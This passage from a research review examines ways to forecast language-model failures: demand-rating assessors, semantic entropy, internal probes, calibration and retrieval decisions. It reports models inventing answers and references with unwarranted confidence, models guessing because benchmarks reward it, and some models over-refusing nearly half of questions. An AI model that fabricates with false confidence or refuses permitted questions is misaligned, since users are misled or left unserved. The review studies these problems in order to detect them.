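Zhou and colleagues tested the assessors in three ways. For familiar tasks, they held back some of the questions from each task. For new tasks, they held back whole tasks, and for new benchmarks they held back whole benchmarks. They compared the 19 ratings with other inputs, including a single answer from GPT-4o to the question of how difficult it thought the item was, from 1 to 5. These are the average AUROCs, with more weight given to the more accurate models:

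| What the assessor receives | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| The question's text, read by a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| An average of numerical codes for the question's words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

The first three rows come from the preprint. The *Nature* version has almost the same results for the 19 ratings, at 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747.

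All three forecasters that used detailed information got worse on new benchmarks, and the word codes did slightly worse than chance. The forecaster that used a single difficulty rating performed almost the same. On new benchmarks, 19 carefully defined ratings improve the AUROC by only about 0.05 over asking a language model how hard a question is. An assessor using six of the ratings scored 0.742.

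An AUROC of 0.747 on new benchmarks still counts against the strict form of Mitchell's claim, which implies a value close to 0.5.

The averages also don't show that the AUROC fell more for reasoning models than for GPT-4o. Between familiar tasks and new benchmarks, it fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o and from 0.85 to 0.71 for the reasoning model o1. The other reasoning models had drops similar to o1's. Leading models now normally reason before they answer, so o1's result is probably the better guide to how well this assessor would work for them.

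The 15 models are all old. The newest from OpenAI was o1, which was the most accurate of the group. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article for general readers, also mentions GPT-5 as a model with stronger reasoning, but the models it names when discussing prediction are GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The article describes the method as about 88% accurate on unfamiliar tasks. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, which is not a percentage of correct forecasts.

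### Atypicality

Of the 19 ratings, atypicality comes closest to measuring rarity. The rater judges how uncommon a task is, or how unlikely the question is to have appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in tests. Zhou and colleagues added this rating because a model may answer a well-known question correctly from memory and so look more able than it is.

Unlike a corpus count, this rating is a language model's guess, made without a search. It applies to the particular question as well as its subject. A newly invented puzzle about coffee mugs could get a high rating, and an old exam question about an obscure statute could get a low one if many websites have copied the exam.

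To see how much each rating mattered, Zhou and colleagues shuffled its values among the questions and measured how much worse the assessors became. Atypicality came tenth out of 19. The most important rating was the demand for knowing what one does and doesn't know, followed by unguessability. They also trained assessors with and without the three extraneous ratings:

| Ratings used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
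|---|---|---|---|
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| All except those three | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| All 19 | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |

The three ratings predict fairly well alone, but leaving them out lowers the AUROC by less than 0.02, so the other 16 must contain much of the same information. A good part of the three ratings' predictive power probably comes from unguessability, because many of the questions are multiple-choice and a model can get some right by luck. For o1, the three ratings alone had an AUROC of only 0.60 on new benchmarks.

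The 20 benchmarks include university entrance tests, law school admission tests, medical calculations, olympiad mathematics and questions about dates. None of them tests obscure programming languages or languages with little online text, so the assessors had little training data from such domains. The results therefore do not show that rarity hardly matters.

The knowledge scales are also broad. Computer science falls under formal sciences, so Python and Brainfuck share a scale, and law, medicine and agriculture share another. The rater can show that a Brainfuck program requires unusual knowledge only by giving it a higher level on that scale or a higher atypicality rating.

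### Failures on easy tasks

A high AUROC on a mixed set of questions can come mostly from separating hard questions from easy ones. Suppose a model fails 80 of 100 hard questions and five of 100 easy ones. A forecaster who knows only which questions are hard would have an AUROC of 0.88, the same as the assessor for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. But she would give the five easy questions that the model fails the same forecast as the 95 that it gets right.

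The real assessors have much more detailed information, so they may well pick out some failures among easy questions. But we can't tell how many from their overall AUROC, because the questions range from ones rated low on every demand to olympiad problems. A fairer test of this would calculate AUROC only over questions with low ratings.

Zhou and colleagues found cases in which both people and GPT-4o rated every demand at 3 or below, yet GPT-4o still failed. They call these cases surprising and suggest that several demands may have been close to the model's limits at once. They also note that a model can answer two similar wordings of a question differently, although both would normally get the same ratings. The close variants in *Humanity's First Exam* should have nearly identical ratings, so an assessor based on demands would miss differences in a model's performance on them.

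*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), a later application of ADeLe, tries to tie the levels more closely to what people can do. It takes questions that people have already answered and uses a language model to estimate from their results what share of the world's population would succeed. Each step up the scale then divides that share by a fixed factor. If the factor is ten, a question that 3% of people can answer is at about level 2, and one that 0.3% can answer is at about level 3.

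Rating difficulty relative to the whole world's population can be misleading for rare domains. A question that every Sepedi speaker finds trivial would get a high difficulty rating because most people don't speak Sepedi, so a model's failure on it would no longer look like a failure at an easy task.

### Forecasts for a new model

Each assessor applies to only one model, so developers have to collect new results whenever they release another. To reduce this work, Zhou and colleagues removed most of the questions whose ratings nearly duplicated those of others. The remaining 6,179 questions gave the 15 models ability profiles similar to those from the full set.

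*100 instances is all you need*, a 2024 paper by Lorenzo Pacchiardi and two colleagues, trains an assessor on the results of many earlier models, so a new model has to answer only a small set of reference questions. This works to the extent that models resemble each other, since the new model's answers show which earlier ones it is most like. However, Zhou and colleagues list the approach among methods that typically do poorly on data unlike their training data. A hundred reference questions are also unlikely to include any from a particular rare domain.

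Such methods are hard to compare when each team tests different models on different questions. PredictaBoard, which Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a standard test for comparing them. It scores a model and a forecaster as a pair, so a pair can do well because the model makes few mistakes or because the forecaster predicts them well.

This can change which model is the better choice. If a model is right 90% of the time and nobody can predict its errors, one answer in ten is an unflagged error. If another model is right 85% of the time and an assessor flags two-thirds of its errors, only one answer in twenty is an unflagged error, though the user also gets some false alarms.

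### The tendency to answer anyway

Item response theory assumes that more ability always helps. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) studies tendencies that can hurt a model's performance when too weak or too strong. One is ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving answers about things one doesn't know. A model withholds correct answers if it has too little of this habit, and makes up answers when it should decline if it has too much.

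They therefore give each question an ideal band, from b₁ to b₂, and multiply two logistic curves:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the model's tendency. The formula for A makes the probability of success exactly 1 in the middle of the band, and an adjustment to the slope, a, keeps it near one half at the edges. With a band from −1 to 1 and a starting slope of 1, a model with θ = 0 is certain to succeed, a model with θ = 1 has a 57% chance, and a model with θ = 2 has a 7% chance.

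Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested whether this helps with forecasts, using 360 questions, each with a passage of text. The passage didn't contain the answer to half of the questions, and the model was supposed to say so. They ran ten models under three sets of instructions, which made them too cautious, neutral or too ready to answer. Assessors that used only ADeLe's 18 demands had average AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.69. The averages rose by about 0.02 when the assessors also used a rating of how much readiness to answer each question called for.

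They had chosen those questions because the tendency should matter there, so they repeated the comparison on six ordinary benchmarks from ADeLe, adding ratings for three tendencies: answering beyond one's knowledge, risk aversion and extraversion. On benchmarks the assessors had not seen, AUROC rose by 0.019 on average, and it rose for 10 of the 12 models. On familiar ones it rose by 0.0015, which could easily be chance. This experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge.

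The first experiment included newer open models, such as Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, but no open model had more than 70 billion parameters. The gains are small but plausible for rare domains, where a model often lacks the answer and whether the user gets a wrong answer or none depends on how readily it guesses.

### Would broader coverage help?

The main objection to assessors is that they do worst on unfamiliar tasks, and tasks in a rare domain are unfamiliar almost by definition. Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for this weakness. The benchmarks often have quite different combinations of demands, so leaving one out of the training data can give the assessor few similar questions to learn from. The benchmarks also contain too few very hard questions to show where the strongest models fail.

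They hypothesise, but did not test, that an assessor could do as well on new tasks as on familiar ones if its training questions efficiently covered the possible combinations of demands. Covering every combination would take 6¹⁹ questions, or about 600 trillion, so the assessor would have to generalise to most combinations from the few in its training data. GPT-4o's small drop on new benchmarks suggests that this is possible for some models.

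As models improve, such training data becomes harder to collect. At the accuracy of the top five models on *Humanity's First Exam*, a thousand questions would produce only 20 to 40 failures for an assessor to learn from.

Coverage can't help if two requests have the same ratings but different results. For example, a bare model may solve a problem in Python but fail it in Brainfuck. An assessor can predict this difference only if the rater gives the two versions different ratings, and a rater that knows little about Brainfuck may not.

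Some evidence suggests that a rater doesn't need to be very capable. When Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUROC on new benchmarks fell only from 0.747 to 0.714. With DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, it was 0.739. They also found that the correlation between GPT-4o's disagreements with the human raters and its own wrong answers averaged −0.06, although it ranged from −0.35 to 0.38 for individual demands.

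But these tests used questions from established benchmarks, mostly on subjects about which even a small model has probably read a great deal. A rater may never have seen an in-house billing format. If one of the format's fields counts days from the end of the month, the rater may treat a request to change a date as ordinary text editing and rate it as easy. The tested model may make the same assumption and get the date wrong, in which case the forecast will have wrongly predicted success.

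The problem wouldn't show up in overall calibration either. On new benchmarks, the ADeLe assessors had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.04. If 2% of an assistant's requests concerned the billing format, and the assessor predicted a 20% chance of error on them when the real rate was 80%, the mismatch would add at most 0.012 to the ECE.

A company could check for this kind of error by testing the format separately. Zhou and colleagues wrote their scales for both people and models, so an employee who knows the format could rate a few dozen requests and compare her ratings with the language model's. The company could also grade the model's answers to those requests to see whether the real error rate is closer to 20% or 80%.

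## Forecasts from the model's own uncertainty

Forecasts can also use signals from the model that has to answer the request, which a rater who sees only the request doesn't have. The model may give similar probabilities to several replies, state low confidence, answer differently when asked again, or show internal activity associated with failure. If Mitchell is strictly right that models lack a sense of when to be unsure, forecasts based on these signals should have an AUROC close to 0.5.

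The signals differ in cost and in the access they require:

| Signal | What the forecaster needs | Extra cost per request |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | The probability of each word in the answer | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | An ordinary chat window | One short reply |
| Agreement between answers | An ordinary chat window | About ten answers and a way to compare them |
| Probe | The activity inside the network, and graded answers to train on | Almost none after training |

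A probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity, can forecast failure before the model writes anything. The model's stated confidence can also serve as a forecast if the user asks for it before the model answers.

### Word probabilities

A model writes an answer one token at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the tokens' probabilities. Three tokens at 90% each give 73%. Long answers are therefore improbable even when every token is highly probable, so forecasters usually average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead.

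Zhang and colleagues found that word probabilities predicted errors better than training-data counts did. But word probabilities mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". A model that splits its probability evenly among these assigns each one only 33%, although all three name the same city.

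When the context gives a model little to go on, it tends to fall back on common words. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, traced this habit to the last step of the network, which turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token. In all four model families they examined, a single direction in this step encodes how common each token is in general text. The further the internal numbers point that way, the more the model favours common tokens:

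P(token | context) ∝ P(token)^λ × L(token)

P(token) is the token's share of general text, L(token) is how strongly the context supports it, and λ is how strongly the model favours common tokens. With λ = 1, this is Bayes' rule. In the earlier cipher example, "exit" was twenty times as common as "emit", but the coded word supported "emit" ten times as strongly as "exit". With λ = 1, "exit" is therefore twice as likely as "emit". With λ = 0.5, the factor of 20 shrinks to √20, or about 4.5, so "emit" is just over twice as likely as "exit".

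Liu and colleagues found that λ fell as a passage supplied more context, stayed high when they shuffled the passage's tokens, and jumped again when they switched to a different article halfway through. It was generally lower in larger models, and significantly lower in 12 of 13 models with extra training in reasoning or mathematics than in the versions without it. Reducing λ to 65% of its normal value in a small Llama model removed 14% of its errors on school mathematics problems. In one of these problems, the unaltered model had divided biscuits among four friends without counting their host. The best setting reduced errors in all nine models they tried, but the reduction was statistically significant in only two.

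They suggest that λ could help detect invented answers, though they did not test this. λ may not work well in rare domains. A detailed question about an obscure file format gives the model plenty of context, which could keep λ low even if the model has never learned the fact it needs.

### Asking the model how sure it is

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested whether models of up to 52 billion parameters could judge their own answers. They started with multiple-choice questions. When the options were lettered, the probabilities the largest models gave to each letter matched their success rates well across a wide range of subjects. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse, because the models chose that option too rarely.

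For open questions, they showed the model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability of "true", which they call P(True). With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. It improved when the prompt included 20 worked examples, and on short answers it also improved when the model could see several other answers it had given to the same question. The worked examples came from the same test as the question, so a forecaster in a rare domain would first have to find or write some graded answers.

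A chatbot user can ask the model for the probability, as a percentage, that its answer is correct. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated before and after solving a problem. Confidence stated afterwards was often better, but not always. On logic problems, Claude's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 afterwards, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. The paper suggests that writing out a long chain of reasoning can produce false certainty. GPT-5.4's ECE on logic problems was already 0.483 before solving. On trivia questions, calibration error was lower and changed less.

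An AUROC of about 0.7 is well above chance, which counts against the strict form of Mitchell's claim. But the calibration error was nearly half, so the percentages Claude gave were badly wrong. Its stated confidence on logic problems was useful for choosing which answers to check first, but not for estimating how often it would be right.

### Ten answers to the same question

A forecaster can also ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues developed, measures this agreement by meaning instead of wording. The model first answers the question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A second model then sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. The last step is to calculate how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

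SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

Here x is the question, c is a group of answers with the same meaning, and P(c | x) is the probability that an answer falls in that group. A forecaster with access to word probabilities can use them to estimate P(c | x). Otherwise, she can use the share of the ten answers in each group, which Farquhar and colleagues found worked about as well.

Suppose someone asks when a small museum opened, and the model says 1924 five times, 1926 three times and 1931 twice. The three shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

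SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 ≈ 1.03 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum entropy, ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

Suppose the user asks for a date in the in-house billing format described earlier. The model counts days from the beginning of the month instead of the end, and gives the same wrong date ten times. All ten answers fall into one group with a share of 1, so SE = −1 × ln 1 = 0. The model would also score 0 if it correctly named the capital of France ten times.

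Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random sample could have given a different answer. This definition excludes consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from training data. They tested six open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, on trivia, general knowledge, biology, search queries and mathematical word problems. Across the 30 combinations of model and subject, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy calculated over wordings instead of meanings.

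Semantic entropy has an advantage in rare domains because it needs no graded examples, so it doesn't depend on training in a particular subject. None of the five subjects was especially rare, but Farquhar and colleagues also had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little else about them online. They split the biographies into 150 claims and turned each claim into questions for GPT-4 to answer. Semantic entropy identified the false claims better than P(True) or asking the model whether a claim was likely to be true.

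Sorting answers by meaning takes extra computation and can go wrong. The program compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, checking whether each implies the other. Ten answers take 18 checks if they all agree and 90 if they all differ. When Llama 2 was asked when a television company launched its digital service, some of its answers gave the full date and others only the year. The program put these in separate groups, and the resulting entropy wrongly suggested that the model was making up the answer.

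Scarce training data can lead to either scattered or consistent errors. In the cipher example with λ = 1, the model gives "exit" a probability of 67% and "emit" 33%, so ten answers would probably include both. If "exit" were 200 times as common as "emit" instead of 20 times, its probability would be about 95%, and all ten answers would have a 61% chance of being "exit". Ten identical answers would give the user no warning, although the model has learned the cipher no better than before. A rare task is therefore most likely to go wrong without warning when it resembles something very common.

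A larger share of the remaining failures may now be consistent errors, like those on the few prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* that GPT-6.2 Astra nearly always got wrong. Asking the model the same question several times would still reveal these failures if its wrong answers varied, as they might when it guesses at a large number, but not if it always counted three mugs when there were four.

### Probes and unfamiliar subjects

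Kadavath and colleagues also trained a model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. They had it answer each trivia question 30 times and recorded the proportion of correct answers. They then added an extra output to the network and trained it to predict that proportion. They call this prediction P(IK), for "I know".

To test how well this carried over to other subjects, they trained one version only on trivia and another on four kinds of task. These are the AUROCs for the model with 52 billion parameters:

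| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on all but the last test |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing stories | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

On story completion, the version trained only on trivia did little better than chance, while the version with more varied training reached 0.853. The model's activity must therefore have contained useful information about these questions that training on trivia alone had not taught the first version to use. More varied training also helped on school mathematics problems, which neither version had trained on.

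The probabilities transferred less well than the rankings. On arithmetic, the trivia-only version had a high AUROC, but its Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where 0 is perfect) was 0.194, compared with 0.042 for the other version. On most unfamiliar tasks, the trivia-only version predicted too many failures. On the school mathematics problems, broader training made the probe overconfident instead. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a probe will predict too many failures rather than too few in a new domain.

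Farquhar and colleagues built a simpler probe that used the network's final internal state to predict whether an answer would be correct. It had an average AUROC of 0.687 and did worse when they trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another.

A probe may also be measuring how hard a question is for any model, which could be estimated by rating the question's demands, without access to the network. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models that were about equally able but had different pretraining data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. So P(IK) contains some information about the particular model, but it probably also reflects general difficulty.

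### When a familiar name switches off a refusal

Probes detect, among other things, whether the model recognises a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues studied this in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), using small open models, mainly Google's Gemma 2. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's activity into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

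Some features were active almost only for known entities, and others almost only for unknown ones. An "unknown" feature became active when the researchers misspelled Michael Jordan's name as "Joordan" or changed "Yellow Submarine" to "Turquoise Submarine". The same features separated known from unknown entities for all four kinds of entity. Strengthening the unknown feature made the smallest Gemma 2 model refuse almost every question, including one about a famous player, and removing it made refusals much rarer.

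Asking the model directly was less informative. When asked whether it was sure it knew a certain player or song, the same model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on how models work internally. A group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default when a user asks a question. If the question mentions a name that is familiar to the model, "known" features suppress this group and the model answers. The model says "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known" features for Batkin, the model named a sport apparently at random.

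This mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the "known" features were active, less strongly than for Jordan but still enough to suppress the refusal. When the researchers inhibited those features, the model eventually refused. When the model was asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it answered that it could not name a paper with confidence. Some of the intervention experiments did not work as expected, and many needed much stronger activity than occurs naturally, so the researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism.

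Predicting failure from whether the model recognises a name therefore has the same weakness as counting documents about a single entity. Both methods should be least reliable for obscure facts about well-known people and places.

A model can know about a subject without being able to do tasks that involve it. Models can describe Brainfuck, a programming language well known among programmers, but the bare models in *EsoLang-Bench* solved almost none of its problems. A request to write a Brainfuck program would probably activate a "known entity" feature, which would make the model less likely to refuse. Ferrando and colleagues warn that the self-knowledge they found may be specific to recalling facts.

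Researchers also looked for features that distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The best one in an earlier Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature was active in sentences about undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire that was still under investigation. The researchers found and tested the feature using the same kinds of entity, so its AUROC may be lower in an unfamiliar domain. The 0.73 figure also does not apply to procedures such as writing code.

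Models can also answer despite a strong internal signal against doing so. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each model's first word, they compared its scores for the most likely opening of an answer and the most likely opening of a refusal, such as "I don't know". The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, but the models still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. The parts of the network that promote an answer tend to act early, while the parts that promote a refusal act later and often too weakly to reverse their effect.

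Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on these parts, and it chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12 percentage points more often than the models did by default. They report that the gains carried over to benchmarks outside its training data. But their unanswerable questions either had no definite answer or lacked the information needed to answer them. A question about a rare file format does have an answer, which the model may not know, and the signal could be weaker for such questions.

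### How post-training changes calibration

Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on the few kinds of answer that get the most reward. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback appeared very poorly calibrated.

They largely corrected this by dividing the scores behind the model's probabilities by 2.5. For a question with two options, a probability of 95% becomes 76%, and 99% becomes 86%. The same number worked for three different tests, which suggests that the training had mostly exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information in it. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that this kind of adjustment can't repair. Developers now use far more reinforcement learning than they did in 2022.

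Developers can also train a model to report its uncertainty. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) waits until a model has finished reasoning, then rewards justified confidence and penalises confident errors. After this training, the model gave low confidence for most of its wrong answers, and its reasoning was no less accurate. The paper concludes that the pretrained model already contained the signal and that training improved how the model expressed it in words. Ferrando and colleagues' results also suggest this, because they found their features in the version of Gemma without chat training, and the same features controlled refusals in the chat version.

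*CALIBER* (2026) trains a reasoning model to make two confidence estimates, each with its own training target. Before reasoning, the model estimates whether it is likely to solve this kind of problem. Afterwards, it estimates whether its answer is correct. Calibration improved on both familiar and unfamiliar tests, and using separate targets mattered most on the unfamiliar ones. The paper's tentative explanation is that the early estimate makes the model judge the problem before it commits to an approach. This may also be relevant to Claude's logic results, where confidence was more reliable before reasoning than after.

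### Credit for saying "I don't know"

A model's uncertainty is useful to the user only if the model acts on it or reports it. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages both. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even guessing a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore scores better on average than abstaining. Developers who want high scores will produce models that guess. Kalai and colleagues expect a few specialised hallucination tests to make little difference while the main benchmarks continue to penalise abstention.

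A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and an abstention scores 0, a model with probability p of being right gains from answering only if:

p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k ÷ (1 + k)

With no penalty for wrong answers, any chance of success makes guessing worthwhile. With a penalty of 1, guessing is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 50%, and with a penalty of 3, only if it is above 75%. A model can follow this rule only if its probability estimates are reasonably accurate. If it overestimates its chances in an unfamiliar domain, it will keep guessing there.

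Experiments support the idea that rewards affect guessing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave several models credit for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without greatly lowering performance, especially in larger models. This shows that developers can reduce guessing, but not that benchmarks are the reason they hadn't done so.

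One widely used benchmark does penalise guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. They tell each model to answer only if it is confident, and they subtract a point for each wrong answer. They also report a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly correct + abstentions)

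The hallucination rate is the share of questions that a model gets wrong among those it doesn't answer fully correctly, not among all questions. In November 2025, GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it was wrong on about 22%. Only three of the 36 models gave more correct answers than wrong ones, so a model that refused every question would have ranked fourth by correct answers minus wrong ones.

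Models have improved greatly since then. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), the company behind the benchmark, removed questions that had become too easy or were already public and added new ones. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the revised version, at 79%, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B has the third lowest, at 8%, and is a very small model if its name reflects its number of parameters. A model can therefore achieve a low hallucination rate without much knowledge, for example by abstaining often.

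The company's overall ranking now gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. Whether that rewards guessing depends on the model. If a model answers 79 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the other 21, one more correct answer adds about 10 ÷ 100 = 0.10 points to its overall score. If the hallucination component is one minus the hallucination rate, a wrong answer subtracts about 5 ÷ 21 = 0.24 points. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above about 70%. For a model that answers 30 questions correctly, the threshold is only about 42%.

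### Wrong answers and abstentions by subject

Two models can give the same share of correct answers and still differ greatly in how often they give wrong ones, because one declines to answer more often. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested models' knowledge of a wide range of entities. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8% of them correctly, but Llama described 30% wrongly and declined to answer about 31%, while Gemma described 59% wrongly and declined only about 3%. Too much caution is also a problem, as GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, declined to answer almost half the questions.

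The error rate can also depend on the subject. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) measured how often models invented academic references in four fields:

| Field | Invented references |
|---|---|
| Language processing and AI | 26.6% |
| Biomedical research | 39.4% |
| Climate and environmental science | 41.8% |
| Structural engineering | 50.1% |

The field mattered more than how the request was framed. The paper attributes the order of the fields to training data, since AI researchers publish most of their work openly online, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. This agrees with Smith and colleagues' finding that models list real references more reliably on topics with more published work. But fields also differ in other ways, and the ranking relies on expected, not counted, coverage in the training data.

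*HalluHard* (2026) found no clear difference between subjects on short questions about art, geography, history, research and science. The two results are compatible. Many of the *HalluHard* questions concerned extremely obscure or invented facts, so they were probably about equally unfamiliar in every subject. References across a whole field range from famous to obscure, and the mix may vary between fields. If so, the rarity of a particular fact is a better guide for forecasting than its subject.

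In *HalluHard*, models abstained much more often on short questions than when writing long, open-ended answers. A model asked for a full report on a local court's procedures may therefore invent a filing deadline, even if it would have abstained when asked only for the deadline. Reasoning made some models more likely to abstain and others less likely.

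## Forecasts from what a search finds

A model that would otherwise invent a court's filing deadline may get it right if it can read the court's rules. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program looks through an index of documents, such as Wikipedia, the web or a company's files, and adds the best-matching passages to the prompt before the model answers.

A forecaster can also use the search to check how many relevant documents it finds, how close the nearest one is to the request, and whether the retrieved text is enough to answer it. She can do this before the model answers, without access to the neural network or its training data. But the index and the training data differ, so the model may have learned something that the search can't find.

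### Searching only for obscure subjects

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) describe their work as the first to decide question by question whether a model should search. They generated 14,000 questions from a database of facts, using 16 templates such as "Who was the director of…?". As a proxy for frequency, they used monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Page views can be looked up from the question alone, whereas Kandpal and colleagues' corpus counts also require the answer.

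GPT-3 did better on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular ones, it got only 19% right, hardly better than a much smaller model (16%). Mallen and colleagues then gave GPT-3 the top Wikipedia passage for every question:

| | Right with the passage | Wrong with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong without it | 17% | 49% |

Searching every time raised accuracy from about 34% to 41%, but a perfect rule for when to search would have reached 51%. The retrieved passage contained a correct answer in 88% of the cases where searching helped, but only 14% of the cases where it hurt.

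Their rule was to search when page views fell below a threshold, which they set separately for each kind of question. The best version, which also used background passages that GPT-3 wrote for itself, got 46.5% right, 5.3 points better than any method that treated all questions alike. With one search program, GPT-3 needed to search for only 40% of the questions, while small models had to search for almost all of them. A threshold fitted to GPT-3 would therefore be wrong for a current model.

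### Other ways to decide when to search

Later methods decide whether to search based on either the request or the model's uncertainty. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) searches if the question mentions entities that are rare in the pretraining text, or if the model's draft connects two entities that never appear together in that text. FLARE, one of the methods surveyed in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), searches when any word in a drafted sentence has a low probability. *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) has the model write a short draft without documents, then decides once whether to search based on how uncertain that draft is.

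*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 35 methods predicted whether an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 could answer questions without searching. The comparison used six sets of 500 questions. SeaKR, which uses the network's internal activity, had the highest AUROC on trivia questions, at 0.78, but scored 0.37, worse than chance, on one set of questions that require combining several facts. The average uncertainty of the words in the answer was a more consistent predictor, with AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.74.

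Fitting a method on one set of questions and testing it on another usually lowered the accuracy of the final answers by less than 4%. Predictions of the model's knowledge worsened more, and the methods tended to search more often. Searching too often is a fairly safe mistake in a rare domain, provided the search finds something useful.

Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, tested whether the request alone would do. They used 27 features, including page views and the type of question. These are the percentages of correct answers on two of their six sets:

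| When the model searches | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.6% | 63.6% |
| Always | 49.6% | 61.0% |
| Depending on page views | 49.8% | 63.2% |
| Depending on its most uncertain word | 50.6% | 65.0% |
| Only when a search would help | 60.8% | 73.6% |

Page views did almost as well as the model's uncertainty and needed no extra run of the model. But the page-view rule searched on 92% of the questions in Natural Questions, so it was hardly different from always searching. Both rules fell far short of the ideal in the last row. The two studies used the same small model, and neither covered a specialised domain.

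### How close the nearest document is

Some search programs score a passage by the words it shares with the request, giving unusual words more weight. Others convert the request and the passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measure how close the two lists are.

In *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026) tested whether the scores a search program gives passages predict good answers. They used 3,610 questions and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The top passage's score had a correlation of 0.16 to 0.23 with answer quality, depending on the search program. Combining that score with other measures of the passages raised the correlation to about 0.3, and adding the model's word probabilities raised it to almost 0.4. It was harder to predict whether the passages would improve on the model's unaided answer.

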